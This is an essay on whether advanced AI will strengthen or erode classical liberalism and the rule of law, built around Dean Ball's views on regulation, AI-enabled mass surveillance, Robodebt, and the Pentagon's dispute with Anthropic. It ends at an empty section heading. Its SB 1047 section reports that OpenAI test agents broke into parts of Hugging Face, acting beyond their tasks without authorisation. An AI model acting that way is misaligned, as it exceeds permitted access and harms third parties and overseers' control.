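# Will advanced AI strengthen or erode classical liberal institutions and the rule of law?

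## Classical liberalism, the rule of law and Dean W. Ball's position

Classical liberalism holds that government should confine itself mainly to security, the rule of law and property rights, and otherwise leave people free. The rule of law means government by general, public, stable rules that bind officials as well as citizens and that independent courts apply. Both ideas took shape when every government needed many people to staff its offices and pay its taxes. Advanced artificial intelligence may come to do much of that work, and political writers disagree about whether this would strengthen or weaken free institutions.

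Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that AI could leave democracy as the only workable form of government, much as the industrial revolution made feudalism unworkable. Brock (2026) quotes the passage in *The Post-Ideological Pose* and rejects it, arguing that material conditions cannot settle how people ought to live together. Ball (2026) raises a darker possibility in *Introducing Intelligence Age*. Rulers have always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and machines might end that dependence.

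Dean W. Ball, who wrote that warning, is an American policy writer and, since July 2026, an executive at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He is a classical liberal who has opposed most proposals to regulate AI, and he is drawn to both answers. In a Harvard lecture in October 2026, he attacked the belief that machines will inevitably displace people in running society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he also conceded that many basic tenets of liberalism may have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors.

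### The rule of law and four tests

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known liberal account of the rule of law in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). Under the rule of law, a government acts by rules fixed and announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how officials will use force and plan their lives accordingly. Hayek compared such rules to a highway code, which governs how everyone drives but lets each driver choose a destination. An official who orders drivers where to go is exercising discretion, which means deciding case by case without a published rule. Hayek thought that economic planning required a great deal of discretion.

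Part of this distrust concerns knowledge. Adam Smith mocked the "man of system", who imagines he can arrange the members of a society as a hand arranges chess pieces. *The Liberal Spirit of System* (Bufton, 2026) quotes the passage as Smith's celebrated takedown of central planning. People, unlike chess pieces, move themselves, and a planner cannot know what they intend to do.

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, considered the rule of law from the lawmaker's perspective. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he described a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, and he drew a requirement from each failure. Laws must be general, published, clear and consistent with one another. They must apply to future conduct, not past conduct, and must not demand the impossible or change too often. Officials must also apply them as written. Fuller thought that total failure on any one of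 these requirements leaves a country without a legal system.

H. L. A. Hart, Fuller's opponent in legal philosophy, replied that a wicked government could satisfy Fuller's whole list. A tyrant can publish cruel rules that are clear, general and stable, and then apply them exactly as written. Hart was right about this, so a classical liberal also needs a limit on what the state may demand. Four tests cover both Fuller's list and this limit.

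1. Is the rule published and general?
2. Does it bind officials?
3. Can a court review its use?
4. Can people refuse to deal with the state without punishment?

The test of publication and generality covers most of Fuller's list, since a secret, retroactive or hopelessly vague rule gives nobody fair notice. The test of whether the law binds officials comes from his demand that they apply it as written, which courts usually enforce through review. The freedom to refuse comes from classical liberalism. A company that turns down a government contract is using the liberty that limited government exists to protect, and a state that ruins the company for it violates that liberty even if a statute allows the reprisal.

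A measure can pass some of these tests and fail others. If prosecutors use a public law only against their enemies, the law passes the test of publication, but its use fails the test of binding officials. None of the tests covers how much of the law the state enforces, an omission that mattered less when full enforcement was too expensive to attempt.

### Ball's career and his stake in the outcome

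Ball came to AI from right-of-centre think tanks. *Biography* lists posts at the Manhattan Institute, where he oversaw a book prize named after Hayek, at Stanford's Hoover Institution and at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. He started the newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2024. In 2025 he spent four or five months in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as the primary staff drafter of *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's AI programme. He then moved to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

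On July 6, 2026, Ball became OpenAI's Head of Strategic Futures. The foundation kept him on as a non-resident senior fellow (Graves and Bodach, 2026, *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*). His team at OpenAI works on catastrophic risk, the labour market and relations between governments and frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. It drafts legislative proposals and internal rules for OpenAI.

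Ball's job at OpenAI gives him an interest in how governments regulate AI. OpenAI would have to obey almost any law he proposes for frontier labs, and it stands to gain from lighter rules. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described the hire as giving a company already deft in Washington someone on its side who knows government. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, traces his moves between government, think tanks and industry in its profile *Dean Ball*.

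Ball has tried to address this worry. In *That Untravell'd World*, published in Hyperdimensional, he wrote that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book, though he might have to stay silent about lawsuits and confidential plans. His essays on the company's website, such as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), carry a note that the views are his own.

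These promises address censorship but do little about the plainer problem that companies hire people who already agree with them. Ball wrote that he took the job because of shared objectives and values. It helps somewhat that he had published most of his political philosophy before OpenAI employed him. But he also wrote that when the offer came, he had been thinking for a few months about joining a lab, so he was probably already considering it in May 2026, when he published the fullest statement of his beliefs.

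### The state as a "tragic necessity"

In the opening post of Hyperdimensional, Ball named security, the rule of law and property rights as government's primary functions. He doubted that the state could make the spread of AI "beneficial", because no one, including the state, knows what that would concretely mean. People would have to work it out together, imperfectly and over a long time. This is Smith's objection to the man of system, applied to AI. Ball also judged that the twentieth century's experiment with an all-capable administrative state had largely failed. Still, he called his work fundamentally conservative, since he credited America's technological promise to free speech, private property and limited republican government.

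Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (May 2026) is about the conflict between those two loyalties. As a libertarian, Ball sees the state as "a kind of tragic necessity", tolerable only because no civilisation we can conceive of could do without it, though he wonders whether AI might one day change that. As a conservative, he fears projects to remake the world from above, including libertarian ones. He thinks the administrative state is strangling the country and that saving it may take the kind of fast, radical change that conservatives distrust. He does not think this conflict can be resolved.

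A critic in Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* asked how a classical liberal could be drawn to the idea of machines running the state if classical liberals oppose top-down schemes. Ball replied that the Industrial Revolution also remade the world in ways nobody could have predicted. He argued that much of it happened to people without their choosing it, and that a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it, yet it ended well. He was candid, and he conceded much to the critic. Hayek could have said that no official ordered the change, but that would have been little comfort to a handloom weaver.

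In practice Ball opposes nearly all AI regulation, including laws on algorithmic discrimination, addiction or pricing, rules against misinformation, and pauses or bans on development. His exception is catastrophic risk, by which he meant, in May 2026, extreme damage from human misuse of an AI system, such as a cyberattack on hospitals or power plants. Apart from the need to prevent mass death, he argues that defence is a large part of why states exist, and that the threat of lawsuits gives companies too little incentive to prevent such damage. If a company worth $800 billion releases a model that someone uses to do $5 trillion of damage, a lawsuit can take only the $800 billion. The other $4.2 trillion falls on other people, and the company has no financial reason to take more care to avoid it because it could never pay that amount.

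The reason Ball thinks may matter most is his prediction that national-security agencies will not ignore a model that can serve as a weapon and, once they understand it, may try to keep it for themselves. He took the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic as an early sign of this. He thinks it is better to define the state's role narrowly now, with private institutions between it and the labs. A libertarian can easily accept the arguments from defence and incentives. The main disagreement is over the prediction, because if the state would otherwise have stayed away, Ball's proposal would bring it in.

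### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarised it as a bill to make developers of powerful models adopt safeguards against critical harms, overseen by a new state body. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and models of similar performance. The first version required a developer who wanted to avoid the heaviest duties to certify before training, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone to build a mass-casualty weapon or do $500 million of damage by cyberattack.

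Ball attacked the bill within days, in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*. He did not mention Fuller, but several of his objections resemble items on Fuller's list. On clarity, he objected that the bill covered models of "similar general capability" without defining the phrase. On contradiction, he objected that some developers had to follow all the guidance of federal, state and expert bodies, with no assurance that these would agree. On impossibility, he argued that nobody can rule out in advance that a general-purpose tool will help a criminal. He had GPT-4 write a phishing email for a supposed IT director at a wastewater plant, and asked whether Apple could guarantee that a MacBook it had not yet built would never do serious harm.

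Some of the attack was weaker. Ball wrote that a developer who turned out to be wrong about safety would be guilty of a felony, but perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. In an email that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he also dismissed the bill's references to models that break the law on their own as science fiction.

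Wiener amended the bill, and by the end Ball was only moderately opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024. In October, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed with him about the bill, published the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Meanwhile, Newsom convened an expert group, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and Wiener later introduced a different kind of bill.

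The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) is mostly about disclosure. It requires developers of the most advanced and costly systems to adopt and publish protocols against catastrophic harm. It also sets up a state channel for reporting critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers, and has the attorney general enforce the law. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, according to the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025). Ball supported it, though he still disliked defining the covered models by computing power.

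Ball explained the change in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that is very concerned about AI risk. About a month after the last amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and he concluded that superhuman coding or mathematics was near. Conversations with SB 1047's supporters had also brought the two sides closer.

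Ball argued that rules create path dependence, so a premature rule can lock a country into a bad order that nobody intended. His example was continual learning, a model's ability to pick up new skills while in use. If engineers achieve it by giving models a much longer working memory, governing them changes little. If models instead rewrite their own internal parameters as they go, the risks are different in kind, and a law written for one case would fit the other badly. He said some measures are good in either case. A duty to publish safety protocols is a plausible example, since it would mostly add paperwork if the danger proves exaggerated and would let outsiders know what each company promised to do if the danger proves real.

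Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, made the case for acting early. He argued that a legislature that waits for clarity may act too late, that early rules give everyone time to learn, and that AI changes too fast for a perfect moment to arrive. Ball replied that democratic government is meant to react. He made an exception for already well-defined threats, such as quantum computers that could break today's encryption, and included parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity. He thought it was still too uncertain how to govern AI systems as a whole. Earlier in the interview, he had said that no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented.

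Later events have supported Wiblin more than Ball, because part of what Ball had called science fiction happened 27 months later. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball, by then at OpenAI, wrote in August that the incident showed agents acting beyond their assigned tasks in ways their operators had neither expected nor authorised, and that people must be open to risks that do not start with a malicious human. As recently as May, he had based his case for regulation only on human misuse. However, the break-in does not match every detail of the 2024 bill, and the danger being real does not make a vague rule any clearer.

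### Ball's opponents

Farrell's *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith* describes a tension within the American right between common-good conservatives and technologists who would let software reshape society. Ball has critics in both camps and among people who fear AI more than he does.

Post-liberals hold that liberalism has failed or is obsolete and that the state should pursue a substantive common good. In *Caesar wept*, in the London Review of Books, Jan-Werner Müller identifies three groups of post-liberals in the United States. The most prominent are self-declared populists, such as the writer Sohrab Ahmari and Senator Josh Hawley, who want to replace Reagan's mix of free markets and traditional morals with a working-class conservatism.

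Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and see regulation as the main danger. Many counted Ball as an ally until 2026, when he and Ben Buchanan, his counterpart in the Biden administration, called in the *New York Times* for guardrails on AI. Compact reports that former allies denounced him on X as a turncoat.

Safety-minded critics think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping human control, and they want binding rules before the danger is obvious. Wiblin counts himself among them. Like many of them, he takes seriously the possibility that an AI system could turn against people, which Ball considers unlikely.

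## What happens when every law can be enforced

No state has ever come close to enforcing all of its laws, because none has had the staff, data and money to do so. Ball thinks people are free partly because of this limit, and that AI will remove it. He argued this in several interviews in March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

He argues that legislatures have passed very broad statutes, and that life under them is tolerable because officials enforce only part of them. Governments can lawfully buy data on where people go and what they do online, but have rarely used it against ordinary people because analysts' time is expensive. AI makes the analysis almost free. He concludes that people can lose much of their liberty without any legislature changing the law.

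### Ball's premises

The claim about statutes is the easiest to accept. Ball made it in an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, which New Savanna's *Government surveillance and AI (the Pentagon vs. Anthropic)* (2026) reprints at length. The economist Gary Becker explained in 1968 that a rational offender is deterred by the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If police catch one speeding driver in a hundred and the fine is $200, speeding costs $2 a trip on average. With a camera on every road, it costs $200. The wording of the statute is the same, but the expected penalty is a hundred times higher, and a legislature that wanted to keep the old balance would have to cut the fine to $2.

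The claim about buying data is mostly right, though the law is changing. On the economics podcast EconTalk (2026), Ball gave the example of a weather app that needs a phone's location and whose maker sells that data. He explained to the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, that American national-security law treats a wiretap as surveillance but does not treat the analysis of purchased data that way. FedScoop (2026) reported that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed under oath in March 2026 that the bureau buys such data. Brokers have sold the locations of people visiting abortion providers, according to the Brennan Center (2026), and could as easily sell those of people visiting gun shops. FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance* reports Senator Tom Cotton's defence that the FBI should be able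 to buy what anyone else can. Unlike private buyers, though, the FBI can use the data to arrest people.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court limited another way police get location data, the "geofence warrant", which makes a company hand over records of every phone near a crime scene. In *Chatrie v. United States* the Court held by 6–3 that obtaining location history this way is a search under the Fourth Amendment, according to Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*. The justices reasoned that people reasonably expect privacy in records of their phone's location. That reasoning might also cover purchased records, but the passage in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) is about police who "demand" the information, not police who buy it. A bill before Congress, the Government Surveillance Reform Act,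 would require a warrant for purchases. Ball's premise holds until that bill passes or a court extends *Chatrie* to purchased records.

Outsiders also know little about what data the police buy. Intelligence agencies published their first report on commercial data in September 2026. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) calls on Congress to require federal police forces to disclose their purchases too.

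Ball recalled an intelligence agency saying it would need eight million analysts to process a year's data. The Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, is a better-defined case. It receives about four million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none of them, according to Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. Immigration agents run about a million searches of that database each year. Officials can look up a name they already have, but hardly anyone reads through the reports to find new names, whereas AI could read them all.

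In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculates how cheaply AI could monitor America's security cameras. He assumes there are 100 million cameras and that a model looks at one frame from each every ten seconds, or about 3.15 million frames per camera per year. Each frame takes 1,000 tokens, the units in which a model reads text and images, and open models cost about 10 cents per million tokens.

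100 million cameras × 3.15 million frames × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 per million tokens ≈ $31.5 billion a year

Patel rounds this to $30 billion. He adds that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year, which would bring the cost to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two.

The sum covers only having a model watch the video. It leaves out getting access to privately owned cameras, moving and storing the video, and acting on what the model flags. Mistakes would account for much of that last cost. The cameras would produce about 315 trillion frames a year, so a model that wrongly flagged one frame in a million would raise 315 million false alarms, nearly one for every American. AI therefore removes the limit on how much can be watched well before the limit on how many cases can be judged. This is some protection as long as people still decide who is guilty. But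 in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney expect systems that fine people on the spot.

Schneier and Penney also argue that when nobody can break a rule unnoticed, a society loses a way to learn which rules it doesn't need. Same-sex relationships and marijuana were first considered immoral and illegal, then accepted but still illegal, and finally accepted and legal. Reaching the middle stage required people to break the law and let others see that doing so caused little harm. Hayek valued liberty for much the same reason, since no one knows in advance which ways of living will turn out well.

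*Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* argues that courts should treat the amendment as a guard against authoritarian government as well as a protection of privacy. A judge who accepted this reading could object to the scale of a surveillance programme even if the government had lawfully bought every record in it.

### Repression and planning

Whether governments would use such tools depends partly on how they use the powers they already have. Freedom House, an American group that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, found that freedom declined in 54 countries in 2025 and grew in 35, the twentieth year of net decline. According to its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), 21 percent of people live in countries with its top rating, Free, down from 46 percent twenty years earlier. The United States scored 81 out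 of 100, its lowest since these scores began in 2002. Due process is among the rights that have declined most, with its average score falling 15 percent in twenty years, according to Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (2026).

AI has had little to do with the decline in freedom so far. Freedom House blames mainly coups, wars, crackdowns and elected leaders who attack their own institutions, and the decline began long before chatbots were widely used. Online repression is often crude too. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that internet freedom worsened in 16 of 38 countries and improved in 8, with the largest fall in Iran, where the government cut most people off from the internet for about 88 days. But the figures show that many governments have a motive for repression. Vesteinsson also writes that federal agents in the United States extensively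 monitored online activists who mobilised over immigration enforcement in Minnesota.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in a 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*, and again in his book *Nexus* (2024), that twentieth-century dictatorships were at a disadvantage because no central office could process all the information it gathered. Markets and democracies spread that work among many people. AI may remove the disadvantage, since it can process enormous amounts of data in one place. If Harari is right, much of Hayek's case against central planning is out of date.

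Harari is probably half right, because processing information was only part of Hayek's problem. Much economic knowledge does not exist until somebody makes an offer or refuses a price, so no computer can process it beforehand. There is better evidence that easier access to information lets a state supervise more. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays by Samuel Hammond, cites a study of the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. They found that railways and telegraphs helped the bureaucracy grow by letting politicians monitor distant officials. Ball's argument depends only on this kind of supervision, since a state can catch a jaywalker without knowing why she crossed the road.

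### The case for even enforcement

There is a respectable case for enforcing every law. When police can punish only some offenders, they have to choose which ones, and Hayek feared that kind of discretion. Officers can stop drivers they dislike, and prosecutors can charge the government's opponents. A machine that fined every speeding driver, including the mayor, would bind officials better than any police force has. Full enforcement might also improve the laws themselves. Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly.

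AI lets officials enforce the law evenly but doesn't require them to. An official with a complete record of everyone's offences can pick an enemy and then look up a crime to charge, which used to take an investigation. Grant's remedy also depends on how many voters the law hurts. Automatic speeding fines would reach millions of them within weeks. Laws against gay sex burdened a small minority, and strict enforcement would have put many of them in prison long before it changed anyone else's vote. A classical liberal could accept automatic enforcement of a short list of rules with modest penalties if a statute obliged officials to apply them to everybody, but the present American code is far from meeting those conditions.

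Cheap legal help is a better reason for optimism. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little with 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. An AI lawyer that cost a few dollars could read a penalty notice, find any mistakes and draft an appeal, though the appeal would help little if the court had no time to hear it. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that citizens can use AI to check the state as effectively as the state can use it to watch them, because AI multiplies whatever power people already have and the state starts with a monopoly on violence. His argument is persuasive about soldiers and police, but less so about courts, where much of the state's advantage comes from having more lawyers and money.

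### Hammond's overwhelmed state

Hammond expects the courts to have no time to adapt. He opens *AI and Leviathan* by asking what would happen if everyone could suddenly buy cheap x-ray glasses. People might get used to being seen naked, line their walls and underwear with lead, or set up a state powerful enough to inspect everybody's glasses. He says AI is barely different, since it can already recognise people by their gait and work out what they type from the sound of the keys.

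Ball worries that the state will gain power over society. Hammond thinks a liberal state will lose power at first, because the Constitution restrains the government far more than it restrains companies, and companies adopt AI faster. Suppose AI makes lie detection almost perfect. The Fifth Amendment stops the state from forcing a suspect to take the test, but an employer could test an employee using only a secret recording of their face.

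In the third essay of the series, he forecasts what follows if the American government barely reforms. AI-assisted lawsuits flood the courts, and disputes move to private AI arbitrators. AI accountants make tax returns so complicated that audits collapse. Agencies can enforce only a small fraction of the laws they are responsible for, and private companies take over security and product safety. By the 2040s, countries have become police states, failed states or open societies whose governments run on AI. A state that sees its authority slipping will be tempted to clamp down, so weakness can lead to tyranny as well as fragmentation.

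Hammond borrows the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" in which liberty survives because state and society are about equally strong. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) later described the two ways out of the corridor as leading to a "despotic" or an "absent" Leviathan, after Hobbes's name for the state.

Hammond's dates are guesses, as he more or less admits, and one of his predictions already looks doubtful. He expected the biggest models to be easy to control, which is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face. The mechanism he describes is more convincing than his timetable. He and Ball could both be right about the same government. It might grow stronger against a waitress with an undeclared second job and weaker against a company whose AI files ten thousand objections. That would be worse for the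 rule of law than either outcome alone, because the state would enforce the law mainly against people who cannot fight back.

Hammond proposes that the state adapt, partly by using AI in its own offices. Government automation can go badly, as it already has in Australia.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover money from people it thought it had overpaid. The scheme used simple automation, not advanced AI. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office recorded income over longer periods, often a whole year. Where fortnightly figures were missing, the system divided the year's income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

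A worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose her job and properly claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the calculation shows an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, and the agency bills her for A$5,850. She owes nothing, but she has to prove it, perhaps with payslips from years ago.

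Before Robodebt, staff pursued roughly 20,000 such cases a year; at its height, the scheme started about that many each week. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected some A$751 million of it. In July 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would need new legislation, and that officials went ahead without any. When tribunal members ruled against individual debts, the department did not appeal the rulings or stop the scheme. The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

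Lawyers had already told officials what was wrong with the scheme, so better software would not have saved it. With published rules and a tribunal, Australia passed two of the four tests on paper. But officials failed in their duty to obey the law, and because processing was cheap, the scheme affected hundreds of thousands of people before a court stopped it.

Advanced AI could make the next case harder to expose, because its calculations may be harder to check than a division by 26. American defendants already struggle to see the source code of the breathalysers used to convict them, as Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* notes, and the few who succeed have usually fought for years. The same essay describes "microdirectives", a proposal by the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett under which a computer would tell each person what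 the law requires in their particular situation. Such an order might be perfectly clear to the person who receives it, but it would not be a general rule that others could read and criticise.

### Bostrom's case for surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best reason to want near-total surveillance anyway. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. This turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody knew that beforehand.

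*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical commentary, quotes Bostrom's hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely" unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output for over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no authority can make all states cooperate, and a few people would cause mass destruction if they could.

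Ordinary policing would not be enough if people could make nuclear bombs at home. If one person in a million wanted to use one, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide, and police who stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis," Nick Bostrom therefore imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI monitors the recordings and alerts human officers. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he acknowledges that such a system could entrench a tyranny.

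Liberals answer that the people who run the surveillance are dangerous too. A system good enough to stop every secret bomb-maker could also stop every opposition party, so a country that trusted the wrong rulers with it might never get rid of them. Governments also tend to keep emergency powers. Hammond points out that American security measures adopted after the attacks of September 2001 outlasted the fear that produced them, and that officials have turned some of them on domestic threats. These are good reasons to demand strong evidence that a black ball exists. But if one does, they do not refute Bostrom, because liberty is of little use to people who die when it leads to the death of a sixth of humanity.

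In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc as a way to avoid the choice. He wants to accelerate defensive, decentralised technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. His examples include air filtering, faster vaccines, secure software and cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are. If clean indoor air stops an engineered virus from spreading, the police have less reason to watch every biologist. Hammond likewise thinks defensive AI may be the best hope of avoiding a clampdown.

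This is the most attractive answer where it works, but it works only against dangers that have a defence, and no filter stops a nuclear explosion. In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin himself considered a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, in case defence and legal liability were too weak. The chips would need regular approval from several international bodies, and the approval would cover every chip or none. The all-or-none rule matters to a liberal because it makes the power to shut down chips much harder to use against one company or one critic.

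### AI that refuses illegal orders

Surveillance states have always needed people to run them, and sometimes those people refuse. Dwarkesh Patel cites the East German border guards who did not shoot on the night the Berlin Wall fell. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a substitute for such refusals in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to design AI agents that refuse illegal actions even when their users order them, and they want the law to place duties directly on the agents without giving them rights. They are especially concerned about agents that work for governments. Such an agent should refuse to help with a coup, and one that had the 2014 legal advice should have refused to send a Robodebt notice.

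A classical liberal has reason to want the government's AI agents to obey the law strictly, but private assistants to refuse only requests that involve serious crimes. If every private assistant refused every illegal request, companies would in effect be enforcing every law through people's phones, and Ball's problem would return even without cameras.

Somebody has to decide what is lawful, even for government agents. Ball invited Klein to read the Communications Act of 1934 and say what "obey the law" means. On EconTalk, he described the Trump administration's position as deciding for itself what is lawful until a court or someone else stops it. Patel recalls that a 2001 law let the government obtain records "relevant" to an investigation, and the National Security Agency used it to collect the phone records of practically the whole country. An AI that deferred to the agency's lawyers would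 have helped with that collection, while one that overruled them would have been acting as a judge without having been appointed.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests that legislators could assess an AI system before the executive deploys it, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. The paper argues that legislators cannot easily define good character in a statute but are used to judging whether a particular candidate has it. This review would help keep out a system built for blind obedience, but it would not settle what a disputed statute means when the system receives an order.

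An AI agent carrying out government orders could refuse those that courts have clearly ruled out and send doubtful ones to a judge before acting. The judge would have to answer quickly, and in public wherever possible. A court that sat in secret approved the US National Security Agency's phone-records programme for years. It took until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed the programme, for a federal appeals court to hold that the statute had never authorised it.

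## Government discretion over AI companies

A contract dispute led to Ball's interviews about surveillance. In the summer of 2024 the Biden administration agreed with Anthropic to use its model, Claude, on the Defense Department's classified systems. The contract prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that find, track and kill a target without any human involvement. A year later the Trump administration expanded the deal to as much as $200 million and kept both restrictions. On EconTalk, Ball said the trouble began when a new official, Emil Michael, reviewed the contracts and decided that the department could not accept such terms.

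In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department but may use it for other customers.

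### Ball's argument in "Clawed"

In *Clawed* (Hyperdimensional), written just before the formal determination, Ball accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The Pentagon could have cancelled the contract, advised contractors against accepting such terms from their own suppliers, or written a procurement rule against them. Instead, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could have "any commercial relations" with Anthropic. Ball doubted that Hegseth had the power to do this. Taken literally, the ban would have cut Anthropic off from cloud computing and chips, and forced Nvidia, Google and Amazon to sell their stakes in the company.

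Ball called this an attack on private property. He sees no difference in principle between this and the military offering to buy everyone's search history from Google and threatening to designate Google a supply chain risk if it declined. The government would pay, but owners who can't set terms or refuse the deal have lost most of their rights as owners.

Ball's comparison with Google fits Hegseth's threat better than it fits the designation. No company has a right to sell to the army, and a ban that covers only military work is close to a buyer deciding not to buy. In Ball's example, the military has no Google product it wants to remove, so designating Google could only be meant to force a sale. Claude, by contrast, was already running on classified systems, and the department had some reason to want it removed.

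Even the narrow ban could do great damage. Ball asked on EconTalk whether Microsoft would have become what it is today if the Pentagon had barred contractors from using Windows on military work in the early 1990s. He also recalled telling foreign governments that found America unreliable to think of themselves as doing business with Microsoft, which is far more stable than Washington. That assurance is harder to believe when a cabinet secretary can turn against a company within a week.

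Ball's second argument in "Clawed" is that executive improvisation has replaced legislation. Americans who want a policy soon no longer start by trying to pass a law. Presidents have only a few years, so they use whatever powers they already hold, even if those fit badly. Both sides of this dispute improvised. Anthropic thought surveillance law was out of date, so it wrote its own limit into a contract. Hegseth responded by using laws meant to protect military supply chains. Neither move settled what the government may do with AI, and the department soon reached an agreement with OpenAI. According to Ball, that agreement lacked Anthropic's contractual protections and relied on OpenAI building systems that could refuse.

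Ball's later job does not explain this argument, since he was defending OpenAI's competitor.

### Making policy by contract

Russ Roberts, the host of EconTalk, put the government's case to Ball. On this view, a private company should not dictate how the department keeps Americans safe, because that is the department's responsibility and voters can remove a president but not Amodei.

Ball partly agrees. Military contracts contain many restrictions, such as a ban on using a satellite service in certain countries. But he distinguishes technical limits, such as a warranty that lapses if a jet flies above a certain altitude, from policy limits, such as a term that forbids the pilot to fly there. Anthropic's clause on weapons is partly technical, because the company thinks today's models are not good enough to make decisions about killing. Its clause on surveillance is harder to describe as technical.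 Ball concedes that the military probably should not agree to policy limits and that companies probably should not try to set them, but he adds that two administrations did agree to such limits and that no law forbids them.

This concession gives the Pentagon a good reason to end the contract, but not to punish Anthropic. The democratic argument also supports Congress's authority more than Hegseth's, since he was not enforcing any statute prohibiting or authorising surveillance. His best argument is that the military depended on Claude, which had been the only language model available for classified work. Officials feared that Anthropic might withdraw it during a military operation, when it would be hard to replace.

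### Two courts, two answers

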